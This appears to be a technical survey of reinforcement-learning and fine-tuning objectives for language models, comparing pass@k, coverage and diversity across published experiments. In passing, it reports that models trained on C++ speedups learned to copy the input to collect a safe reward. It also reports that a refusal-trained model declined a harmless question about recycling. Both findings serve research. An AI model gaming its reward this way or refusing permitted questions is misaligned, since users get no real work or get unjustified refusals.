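The last row of the table shows PKPO, a method by Walder and Karkhanis that maximises pass@k for one chosen k. It gives almost no weight to a prompt with P = 0.5, because 16 attempts at that prompt nearly always include a success.

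### MaxRL in training

Image classification allows a direct comparison with training on log P, because the network's probability for the correct label is known. Tajwar and colleagues trained a network from scratch on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, treating each predicted label as a rollout. With 1,024 or more rollouts per image, MaxRL came close to ordinary training on log P. GRPO improved but stayed behind, and REINFORCE hardly learned. Small step sizes may explain some of REINFORCE's failure. P starts at about 0.001 for every image, so the factor 1/P in the log P gradient acts like a learning rate 1,000 times higher, and the highest rate they tried was only 10 times the standard one.

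The next experiments used tasks where P is unknown. In one, a transformer with 3 million parameters learned to solve mazes from a training set of one million. It was first given brief supervised training so that it would sometimes succeed. After 9,000 steps, MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze did better than RLOO with 128. (RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that subtracts the mean reward of the other rollouts.) MaxRL with 16 rollouts did better than GRPO with 128.

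Another run trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small language model, on the GSM8K math problems for 50 epochs. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs, while MaxRL overtook them only after about 30. The table gives final results with 128 rollouts per prompt for a longer maze run with smaller batches and for the GSM8K run.

| Training | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1,024 |
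|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 43.0 | 29.3 | 48.8 |
| PKPO with k = 16 | 74.5 | 77.9 | 30.7 | 75.9 |
| MaxRL | 84.4 | 94.3 | 33.2 | 83.4 |

On GSM8K the methods differ by a few points at pass@1 and by more than 30 at pass@1,024. MaxRL also beat PKPO at pass@16, which PKPO maximises, scoring 92.2 to 76.7 on the mazes and 60.3 to 53.6 on GSM8K.

The largest runs trained the base versions of Qwen3 1.7B and 4B on about 50,000 mathematics problems, for 1,000 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. All methods trained only on fresh rollouts with no KL penalty, so the comparison isolates the advantage formula. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO at pass@1. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, its pass@k was also higher than both GRPO's and the base model's.

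The claim that MaxRL is up to 20 times as efficient at test time comes from these runs. The figure compares how many samples the two trained models need to reach the same pass@k, assuming a perfect verifier picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. The ratio was between 2.3 and 19.2 on the four main benchmarks and reached 20.5 on four others. The ratio can be large even when the models' success rates are close. For example, if one model reaches 60% with 50 samples and 61% with 1,000, a second model that reaches 61% with 50 samples counts as 20 times as efficient. The saving applies to someone who draws many samples and can check them, as in programming or formal proof, but not to someone who draws only one.

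Without a verifier, a user can take the most common answer instead. With 4,096 samples per question, this method solved 8 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025 for the 4B model trained with MaxRL and 7 for the one trained with GRPO. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, the scores were 14% and 7%. With a perfect verifier and the same number of samples, the MaxRL model solved 27 of the AIME problems, while the GRPO model and the base model each solved 23. The MaxRL model solved three problems that neither of the other models did, but only 15 of its 12,288 attempts at those three were correct.

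Tajwar and colleagues also compared MaxRL with maximising $\sqrt{P}$, which is the q-loss objective at q = 0.5 up to constants. On GSM8K, MaxRL led by about 20 points at pass@2,048. With Qwen3 4B, it matched or exceeded the square root on all four benchmarks. These results favour the likelihood end of the family over the middle, although they tested no value between 0.5 and 1, where Lin and Ie found their best cold-start results. The test compares estimators as well as objectives, because the square-root method also estimated P from the rollouts, which kept its weight finite. With 16 rollouts and a very small P, that weight averages 2, against 16 for MaxRL.

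A later comparison by Song and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the MaxRL paper, was less one-sided. They trained a model with 757 million parameters on mathematics problems. REINFORCE had higher accuracy, at 24.81% against 23.99%, but MaxRL solved more problems when it had several attempts. They also used older copies of the model to generate rollouts, so that sampling and training could run at the same time. In that setup, MaxRL trains the model towards the older copy's successes, so its step no longer estimates the gradient of log P for the current model.

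### A continuous parameter for pass-or-fail rewards

MaxRL ties the objective to the sampling budget, so a developer who can afford 64 rollouts per prompt gets the objective for 64. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, adds a separate parameter γ, which has the same meaning as q here. The starting point is the binomial series for the q-loss weight:

$$P^{-q} = 1 + q(1-P) + \frac{q(q+1)}{2}(1-P)^2 + \dots$$

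Truncating this series after N terms again gives a weighted sum of pass@k gradients. The first four weights are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25 at q = 1, as in MaxRL, and 1, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.078 at q = 0.5.

As with MaxRL, there is a step whose average is exactly the gradient of the truncated objective. It is the average SFT gradient over the K successes, multiplied by

$$\alpha_K = \frac{\Gamma(N+q)}{\Gamma(N+1)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(K+1)}{\Gamma(K+q)}$$

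where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For 16 rollouts, the multiplier is:

| Correct outputs out of 16 | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 | q = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 1 | 3.08 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At q = 1 the multiplier doesn't depend on the number of successes. Below 1, training takes smaller steps on groups with few successes, and above 1 it takes larger ones. Steps based on a single success are the noisiest, because there are no other successes to average with. Zheng separates the noise into a part due to the random number of successes and a part due to differences between successful outputs. In the cases plotted, both parts grow with q, and they grow faster when P is small.

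The step is unbiased only for the truncated objective. With 16 rollouts, q = 0.5 and P = 0.001, its average weight is 4.5, while the true q-loss weight is 31.6. The average of 4.5 is close to GRPO's 3.9, so GRPO and q = 0.5 also resemble each other for small groups.

Zheng argues that the value of q closest to log P need not be the best one, and proposes choosing q by how much a given metric improves per unit of step length. In an example with two prompts, P is 0.5 for one and 0.001 for the other, each prompt has its own parameters, and the gradient of P has length 1 for both. With 16 rollouts, total pass@1 improves by 1.41 per unit of step length at q = 0 and by 1.12 at q = 1. For pass@1,024, the improvement is 260 at q = 0 and 365 at q = 1. A user who samples once would therefore choose a lower q than one who samples a thousand times.

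This criterion considers only the next small step, over which a metric improves fastest along its own gradient. For pass@1, it therefore always selects q = 0 if noise is ignored. MaxRL's results suggest that this choice is not best over thousands of steps, since MaxRL finished ahead of RLOO at pass@1 and ahead of PKPO at pass@16. Progress on hard prompts may improve the metric only later in training, which a one-step rule does not measure. *RL2ML* contains no training runs, so it is unknown whether choosing q this way would improve a real model.

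### When every rollout fails

At P = 0.001, MaxRL skips the 98.4% of groups of 16 that contain no correct output. It gives the remaining groups a larger weight, which helps, but N limits how much. Under the same idealised conditions as the earlier escape times, going from P = 0.0001 to P = 0.5 takes about 630 units of time with the series cut at 16 terms, compared with 9,998 for expected reward and 8.5 for log P. For a fixed N, the time is still inversely proportional to the starting probability, as it is at q = 0.

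Failures do carry some information, because making a wrong output less likely makes all other outputs more likely, including the correct ones. One version of MaxRL uses this by giving every output in a failed group an advantage of −1. At P = 0.001 with 16 rollouts, the failed groups contribute 0.98 to the total weight of 15.9. Tajwar and colleagues dropped this part because training went better without it, so the method they ran follows the series cut at N − 1 terms.

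Davis and Recht avoid the truncation by sampling until a success appears. At P = 0.001 this takes 1,000 samples on average, and if the model cannot solve the prompt, sampling never ends.

A prompt that gives no signal can still benefit from training on other prompts. In the runs with SmolLM2 and Qwen3, models trained with MaxRL produced at least one correct output for a larger share of the training prompts than those trained with GRPO, throughout training. Training on other prompts helps only if the prompts have something in common and the model can already solve some of them.

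More informative feedback gets around the problem more directly. If the text of the correct answer is available, Lin and Ie's GARL gets a non-zero score from every rationale. If the reward is graded, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend MaxRL by treating every reward level as a separate pass mark. Their objective, TailRL, is the average log-probability of exceeding a pass mark drawn at random between 0 and 1:

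$$J = \int_0^1 \log \Pr(r > \tau)\, d\tau$$

With a right-or-wrong reward, every pass mark describes the same event, and the objective is log P. With a graded reward, the outputs that exceed a pass mark share its credit equally. Suppose four outputs have rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Three of them share the credit for the range up to 0.2, two share it for the range from 0.2 to 0.5, and the best one gets all of it for the range from 0.5 to 0.9. Their weights are then 0, 0.07, 0.22 and 0.62. The best output has nearly three times the weight of the second best, although its reward is less than twice as high.

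In one test, Qwen3 1.7B was trained to rewrite slow C++ programs, with the speedup as the reward for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. At first, only 2.1% of outputs were both correct and faster than the original. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input, which is always correct and earns a reward of 1. The model trained with TailRL wrote more incorrect programs, but its average reward rose to 2.92, and on average the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original.

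Ramasubramanian and colleagues also varied the starting model on mazes, using models whose rate of finding a shortest path ranged from about 1% down to 0.01%. With 16 rollouts per maze, TailRL improved even the weakest model, while GRPO and RLOO did not improve it reliably. The reward gave partial credit for ending closer to the goal, so a group of outputs could contribute to training even if none of them found a shortest path.

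## Does the choice of divergence keep a model's answers varied?

RLVR usually makes a model more accurate on a single attempt, but the base model can overtake it when both get many attempts. In Kruszewski and colleagues' experiments on formal proofs, the GRPO-trained model was far ahead at pass@1, but the base model had overtaken it by pass@16.

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. But the base model scores higher with seven or more attempts per problem, and at 256 attempts it averages 99.7%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

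A model's pass@k can fall below the base model's only if its success probability has dropped on some problems. Pass@k does not directly measure variety, since a model that writes the same correct proof every time has a perfect score. But variety helps pass@k on new problems, where a model with several approaches is more likely to have one that works. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds the drop in problems where the base model sometimes gives the right answer but gives a wrong one more often. Concentrating on the most common answer helps only when that answer is right, so it hurts on these problems. The evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

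### Accuracy and coverage on formal proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG, their α-divergence algorithm, in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to write Lean. They kept 200 of about 10,000 solvable problems for testing. Each training run had 200 steps with 512 proofs per step, which for α-DPG meant four attempts at each of 128 problems.

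GRPO, RLOO, ReMax and GPG served as baselines without a KL penalty. This version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so it stays close to plain expected reward. Three more baselines are meant to keep answers varied: GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1), a method by He and colleagues that gives more reward to unlikely correct proofs, and direct training on pass@k.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Test problems solved in 256 attempts |
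|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 | 173 |
| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 | 162 |
| RLOO | 70.5 | 81.5 | 163 |
| ReMax | 69.5 | 84.5 | 169 |
| GPG | 71.8 | 81.0 | 162 |
| GRPO with strong KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 | 174 |
| Extra credit for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 172 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 | 175 |
| α-DPG, α = 1 (printed as 0) | 61.8 | 88.0 | 176 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 (printed as 0.25) | 62.0 | 88.5 | 177 |
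| α-DPG, α = 0.1 (printed as 0.9) | 67.0 | 86.0 | 172 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.001 (printed as 0.999) | 71.7 | 81.5 | 163 |

At α = 0.001, α-DPG behaves much like the baselines without a penalty, as the theory predicts. At α = 0.75 it solves 15 more problems than GRPO, but each attempt is less likely to succeed. No method is best on both the number of problems solved and the success rate per attempt.

The smaller gaps in coverage are weak evidence of a real difference. Pass@256 was 86.0 at α = 0.04, 81.5 at α = 0.03 and 83.5 at α = 0.02, so chance can probably shift a run by several problems. The model trained with α = 0.75 solved three more problems than the one trained with the strong KL penalty. Even if the two models differed only on those three problems, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25.

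Kruszewski and colleagues also sorted the problems by how often a model's attempts succeed: at least 80% for easy problems, 20–80% for medium ones and below 20% for hard ones. After training with GRPO or α = 0.001, many medium and hard problems became easy, but others went unsolved within the same number of attempts. With α = 0.75 or the strong KL penalty, fewer problems became easier and only three became unsolvable.

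They measured variety directly by counting the tactics and premises in 256 attempts at each problem. A tactic is a command that simplifies what remains to be proved, and a premise is an earlier theorem that the proof uses. The table gives the Shannon entropy of each set of counts and, in brackets, the number of equally common items that would have that entropy.

| Training | Tactics | Premises |
|---|---|---|
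| Base model | 2.81 (17) | 4.14 (63) |
| GRPO | 1.64 (5) | 2.60 (13) |
| GRPO with strong KL penalty | 2.67 (14) | 3.94 (51) |
| Pass@k training | 2.84 (17) | 4.27 (72) |
| α-DPG, α = 0.75 | 2.65 (14) | 3.87 (48) |
| α-DPG, α = 0.001 | 1.57 (5) | 2.54 (13) |

α = 0.75 and the strong KL penalty are also nearly the same by this measure. The counts include failed attempts, so some of GRPO's drop may come from failing less often. Still, on one problem examined closely, GRPO's model wrote 16 identical proofs.

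### A penalty that rehearses old answers

α-DPG uses a divergence as its whole objective, whereas *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward and adds a divergence from the initial model as a penalty. The initial model first answers each training prompt eight times. A prompt counts as mastered if at least six answers are correct, or at least seven for the stronger of the paper's two models. Training on mastered prompts uses only the penalty, multiplied by a weight η, while training on the other prompts uses ordinary reinforcement learning without the penalty.

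With forward KL, the penalty amounts to SFT on correct answers from the initial model, so the model keeps training on answers it could already produce. Another version of the penalty uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric alternative to KL.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries on the Bird dataset, and used a second dataset, Spider, to test whether the skill carries over to other databases. Greedy accuracy is the score for a single answer produced by choosing the most likely token at each step. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with looser clipping.

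| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward-KL rehearsal | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| JS rehearsal, η = 0.01 | 59.8 | 68.1 | 76.4 | 80.8 |
| JS rehearsal, η = 0.2 | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
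| JS penalty and reward on all prompts | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

On Bird, forward and reverse KL give almost the same coverage. On Spider, forward KL scores five points higher than reverse KL at pass@16, but still well below the initial model. With α-divergences, in the orientation used here, pass@16 on Spider rises from 80.1 at α = 0.2 to 82.5 at 0.5 and 83.6 at 0.8.

The method changes the divergence and also stops rewarding mastered prompts. The run with η = 0.01 helps separate the effects of these two changes because its penalty is almost switched off. On Spider, this run raised pass@16 by 4.1 points over DAPO, and increasing η to 0.2 added another 3.3, so more than half of the improvement came with hardly any penalty. On Bird, removing the mastered prompts from reinforcement learning did not help, and the stronger penalty added 4.3 points.

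The setting in the last row of the table applies both reward and penalty to all 8,958 prompts. It has the best coverage of any trained model and beats the initial model on Bird, but its greedy accuracy is 1.1 points lower than GRPO's. Li and colleagues advise against it because of this lower accuracy and because it rehearses answers to prompts that the initial model may have solved only once in eight attempts. A user who can run many queries and check the results might still prefer it.

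On mathematics, they averaged pass@k over seven benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 55.1 | 65.4 |
| GRPO | 51.8 | 67.7 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 49.6 | 68.0 |
| Forward-KL rehearsal | 54.4 | 70.4 |
| JS rehearsal | 54.2 | 70.7 |

Rehearsal recovered most of what GRPO lost with Llama. With Qwen, GRPO caused no average loss, but rehearsal still added about three points.

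Li and colleagues also tested the SQL-trained Llama models on mathematics problems. The initial model averaged 60.4, compared with 61.0 after training with forward-KL rehearsal, 52.4 with GRPO and 48.5 with the reverse-KL penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reverse KL protects old knowledge better than forward KL, because it can shift probability towards rewarded answers without disturbing the rest. But the textbook uses "forward KL" to mean SFT on new texts, whereas rehearsal is SFT on the model's own old answers.

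### Divergences within a group of rollouts

Wang's APO also makes the α-divergence the objective, but applies it to the eight rollouts for each prompt. The target $t$ gives rollout $i$ a probability proportional to $e^{A_i}$, where $A_i$ is its GRPO advantage. The model's distribution $p$ over the group depends on how much each rollout's probability has risen since it was sampled. APO weights each rollout's gradient by $(t(i)/p(i))^{\alpha}/\alpha$, the same form as in α-DPG.

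Training starts close to forward KL and moves towards reverse KL according to the rule

$$\alpha = 0.9 - 0.55 \times \text{confidence} \times \text{improvement}$$

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. Confidence is high when $p$ has low entropy, and improvement is high when the mean reward is well above its running average. If confidence is 0.8 and improvement is 0.5, α is 0.68. If the model is confident but the mean reward has stopped rising, α returns to 0.9. Another version chooses α so that the effective number of rollouts is half the group size.

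Wang trained Qwen3-1.7B on level 3 problems from the MATH dataset, comparing these two versions with a fixed α of 0.6 and two other algorithms. All five ended with a mean reward of about 0.6 to 0.7. Wang did not report pass@k, so the experiment does not show whether α affected coverage.

The published algorithm helps to explain the similar rewards. It makes one update per batch and measures $p$ relative to the model that wrote the rollouts. That model is still unchanged when the update is computed, so $p$ is 1/8 for every rollout. If two of the eight are correct, the weights of correct and wrong rollouts differ by 2.68 at α = 0.9 and by 2.35 at α = 0.35, so α makes little difference. All correct rollouts get the same weight, including those the model rarely writes. Confidence is also 0 when $p$ is uniform, so the rule would keep α at 0.9. Using each batch for several updates would give α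 more influence. However, Wang found that values of α below about 0.3 caused entropy to collapse, which this calculation does not predict.

The objective in *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) separates the distribution of responses with above-average reward from the distribution of those with below-average reward, and the trained loss estimates the divergence between the two. According to the paper's theory, the ideal model produces only above-average responses. If the reward is simply right or wrong, the formula implies that correct responses keep the same relative proportions as in the reference model, whichever of the paper's six divergences is used, so the resulting distribution is the same as α-DPG's target.

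One study trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems and ranked eight methods on five benchmarks. The average ranks over the six combinations of model and training set, where 1 is best, were 4.9 for GRPO, 4.3 for KL, 3.4 for reverse KL and 3.0 for JS. The gains in accuracy were often small. On one training set, the smaller model scored 60.6% on MATH500 with GRPO and between 61.2% and 61.9% with the six divergences. The study reports only pass@1, although its 16 samples per problem were enough to compute pass@16.

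### Simpler ways to keep coverage

Kruszewski and colleagues trained 13 versions of α-DPG but tested GRPO with only one strong KL penalty. GRPO scored 70.0 at pass@1 and 81.0 at pass@256 without a penalty, and 60.7 and 87.0 with β = 0.1. α-DPG at α = 0.1 scored 67.0 and 86.0. A straight line between the two GRPO results gives a pass@256 of 82.9 at the same pass@1. But α-DPG's intermediate models lie above the straight line between its two extremes, and GRPO's might too. Checking this would require GRPO runs with other values of β.

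The method that gives extra credit to unlikely proofs matches α = 0.1, with a pass@1 of 67.7 and the same pass@256. Pass@k training kept the base model's coverage but hardly improved its accuracy. That run may have been too short, because it used half the learning rate and only 16 problems per step, with 32 attempts at each. Over 200 steps it worked through 3,200 problems, compared with 25,600 for α-DPG.

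For a KL penalty, strength can matter as much as direction. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses a model that can solve problems by several strategies with different success rates. Let $b_s$ be strategy $s$'s share in the reference model and $R_s$ its success rate. With a forward-KL penalty of strength β, its share in the best model is

$$w_s = \frac{\beta\, b_s}{\lambda - R_s}$$

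where λ makes the shares sum to 1. Under reverse KL, the share is proportional to $b_s e^{R_s/\beta}$. Suppose the reference model uses two strategies equally often, and they succeed 90% and 70% of the time.

| Share of the weaker strategy | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 11.9% | 0.0000002% |
| Forward KL | 19.1% | 2.4% |

When the penalty is weak, the model ends up mostly using the better strategy with either forward or reverse KL. With forward KL, the weaker strategy still appears in almost every set of 256 samples, whereas reverse KL practically removes it.

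Either KL penalty preserves the proportions among equally rewarded answers, so those that the base model rarely gives remain rare. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al.) therefore rescales the rewards so that the target distribution gives substantial probability to every high-reward region. Rescaling improved variety with either penalty, and neither worked without it.

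*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the collapse to the reward term and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each reward by the model's probability of that outcome. If training treats the divisor as a constant, this gives the forward-KL gradient towards a target proportional to the reward, so the remedy amounts to a change of divergence.

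More variety is not always useful. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward-KL one when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, and suggests that forward KL kept entropy too high. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty preserves variety if the base model is already capable, though it lowers training accuracy, and that it can limit how much a weak base model improves.

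Changing the training problems may be simpler than changing the divergence. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sorted problems by how many of eight attempts the base model got right. Training only on problems it failed every time raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it. During ordinary RLVR, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had never solved, but over time it lost the ability to solve more and more of the others. The newly solved problems contradict Kruszewski and colleagues' conclusion that RLVR only reweights what the base model can already do.

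The result agrees with the gain Li and colleagues got from removing mastered prompts, and with the MaxRL experiments, which gave hard problems more weight. It suggests another baseline for α-DPG: GRPO stopped early, when its pass@1 is also 62%. If that model solved as many problems as α-DPG does at α = 0.75, α-DPG's advantage would come from training less on easy problems.

### A different optimum or a different path

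The target is the same for α = 0.75 and α = 0.001, so it cannot explain the large difference between them. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot represent the target may have a different best approximation for each α, or that α may change the path training takes.

Dymetman shows both effects in a model small enough for exact calculation. Each output has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if the first and last tokens match. The base model is correct 35% of the time. The trained model generates the third token from the second alone, so it cannot represent the base model's distribution over correct outputs.

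Dymetman trained the model on reward with a reverse-KL penalty. With β = 0.2, the outputs 000, 111 and 222 together had 97% of the probability. A model can write these by repeating the previous token, so it doesn't need to remember the first. With β = 0.1, 000 alone had 97%, although the target spreads its probability over nine outputs. The best approximation under forward KL stayed much closer to the target but was correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model. For this model, choosing a divergence means choosing between accuracy and variety, and longer training would not change that.

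Dymetman then gave the model both earlier tokens as input, so that it could represent the target. With a weak penalty, training still collapsed, because the early steps pushed the model towards a single correct output. Starting from a model trained with a moderate penalty greatly reduced the collapse, which shows that the result also depends on the path training takes.

Kruszewski and colleagues propose, but have not run, a test on real language models. They would train one model on a curriculum that moves gradually from near forward KL towards reverse KL, lowering α from near 1 to near 0, and compare it with a model trained near α = 0 from the start. If the curriculum preserves more variety, the path α takes matters, but if coverage is the same, the best approximation at the final α probably determines the result. The last stage would have to be long, because a model that had just reached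 the final α would still have much of the variety from earlier stages. Wang's schedule moves α in the same direction, but without coverage measurements it doesn't show whether the path matters.

### When the check concerns behaviour

Kruszewski and colleagues warn that the trade-off may be less acceptable outside mathematics. At α = 0.75, 38% of attempts at the test problems fail, compared with 28% at α = 0.001. Failed proofs only waste computing time, because Lean rejects them. If the check tested whether an answer reveals private data, each failure could harm someone. Kruszewski and colleagues point to related methods that apply the check again when the model is in use, which requires a reliable check that can run then.

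Following the check closely also has risks if the check is imperfect. Haldar and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests, using a learned model of human preferences as the reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with GRPO also refused harmless questions, including one about how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint. When trained with a hybrid objective that also used examples of good and bad responses, the model answered the recycling question and still refused to generate fake credit card numbers.

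## Does the same parameter improve token-level fine-tuning?

When the q-loss applies to whole answers, training has to estimate the success probability P from sampled rationales. Ordinary SFT has no such problem, because the model outputs the probability of every target token directly. Several groups have therefore applied the q-loss to each token of a demonstration and added up the results:

$$L_q = \sum_t \frac{1 - p_t^{\,1-q}}{1-q}, \qquad p_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

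At q = 1 the token-level loss is standard SFT. At q = 0 each token contributes $1 - p_t$, so training maximises the expected number of correct tokens if the model sampled each one given the preceding demonstration tokens. The text still comes from the dataset, as in all SFT, so the q = 0 loss resembles reinforcement learning only in its formula.

### The push on one token

A language model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Let $p$ be the probability of the target token. Raising the target's own score increases $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, and the derivative of the q-loss with respect to $p$ is $-p^{-q}$. A gradient step therefore raises the target's score in proportion to

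$$p^{-q} \times p(1-p) = p^{1-q}(1-p)$$

The step lowers the score of every other token $i$ in proportion to $p^{1-q} p_i$. The factor $p^{1-q}$ therefore changes the size of the step on the scores but not its direction.

| Probability of the target token | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0 | q = −9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.032 | 0.001 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.09 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
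| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.09 | 0.035 |

Standard SFT makes the largest updates on the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. For a given q, the update is largest when the token's probability is $p = (1-q)/(2-q)$, which is 0.5 at q = 0 and 0.91 at q = −9.

There is another way to read the factor. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026), the target at each position is a mixture, in which the observed token gets a share γ and alternatives get the rest. Suppose the alternatives are simply the model's current predictions π, held fixed, and let δ be the distribution that puts everything on the observed token. The step on the scores is then

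$$\gamma\delta + (1-\gamma)\pi - \pi = \gamma(\delta - \pi)$$

Setting $\gamma = p^{1-q}$ gives exactly the q-loss step. At q = 0, training on a token with p = 0.1 is like training on a target that is 10% the observed token and 90% the model's own prediction.

### Three tokens, two different losses

If a model gives the three tokens of a demonstration probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the probability of the whole text is 0.0081. The table shows the factor by which each version of the loss multiplies a token's ordinary SFT gradient.

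| | q = 1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token, first and second tokens | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Loss per token, third token | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Loss on the whole text, every token | 1 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |

Applied to the whole text, q changes how much this demonstration counts relative to others, but its three tokens keep equal weight. Applied to each token separately, q = 0 gives the third token one ninetieth of the weight of each of the other two. That token might be a typing error or the one step of the argument that the model hasn't learned.

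Wu and colleagues first derive dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) for whole texts, then apply it to single tokens for numerical stability. This switch also changes the training weights substantially. If a text has 500 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, its whole-text weight at q = 0 is about $10^{-48}$, while each token's weight is 0.8.

### Where each end wins

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li and colleagues tested when unlikely tokens are worth learning. They sorted tasks by the average probability that a base model gives to the training tokens. This average is about 0.8 for worked mathematics solutions, a little over 0.5 for medical reasoning, and between 0.01 and 0.07 for synthetic puzzles about words drawn in character art, which are rare in pretraining data.

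Each model made one pass through the data. The puzzle scores are the percentage of exact answers and the others are averages over benchmarks. (The medical figures here are plain means of the ten benchmark scores, because the averages printed in the paper do not match them.)

| Task | Model | Before training | q = 1 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| | DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 19.1 |
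| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.2-3B | 19.7 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 22.7 | 50.5 | 49.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28.6 | 35.1 | 35.4 |
| Puzzles | Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |

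The loss at q = 0 clearly performs best on mathematics, but models trained with it solve no puzzles. On a looser measure of how closely an answer resembles the right one, Qwen2.5-7B's puzzle score rose from 44.9 to 82.5 with training at q = 1 and fell from 44.9 to 10.2 with training at q = 0. The learning rate is unlikely to explain the poor puzzle results. Li and colleagues tried several rates with one model per task and saw little change between 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁴.

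They also varied q from 0.9 down to −9 on the two extreme tasks, using one model for each. On mathematics, accuracy rose as q fell to about 0, then stayed level. On puzzles, it was highest at q = 0.9 and fell quickly as q approached 0. Neither curve peaks in the middle of the range, unlike Lin and Ie's cold-start results for whole answers.

Puzzles are a cold start at the token level, and the failure looks like the slow escape described earlier. The q = 0 loss maximises the average probability of the training tokens, yet after training on puzzles, the q = 1 model gave those tokens a higher average probability than the q = 0 model did. Training with q = 0 had therefore made little progress on its objective.

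Further experiments mostly fit the same pattern. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B trained on programming, q = 0 led 77.8 to 74.7. In seven languages with little training data, including Wolof and Nepali, q = 1 led 16.1 to 11.5 with Llama-3.1-8B and 16.2 to 13.3 with Qwen2.5-7B.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions and had an automatic judge compare the answers. The q = 0 model won 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. The learning rate also fell, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the smallest model to 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest, although they present the test as varying only model size.

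### Why ignoring tokens helps in mathematics

On mathematics, Li and colleagues got about the same results as at q = 0 by keeping the ordinary log-loss but skipping every token with a probability below 0.2. The four models in the table averaged 10.3, 18.7, 32.0 and 38.2. Most of the damage under the log-loss came from the least likely tenth of the tokens. Training only on the most likely tenth beat standard SFT on all tokens, whichever loss they used. The exact shape of the q-logarithm therefore seems to matter little here, as long as training ignores the unlikely tokens.

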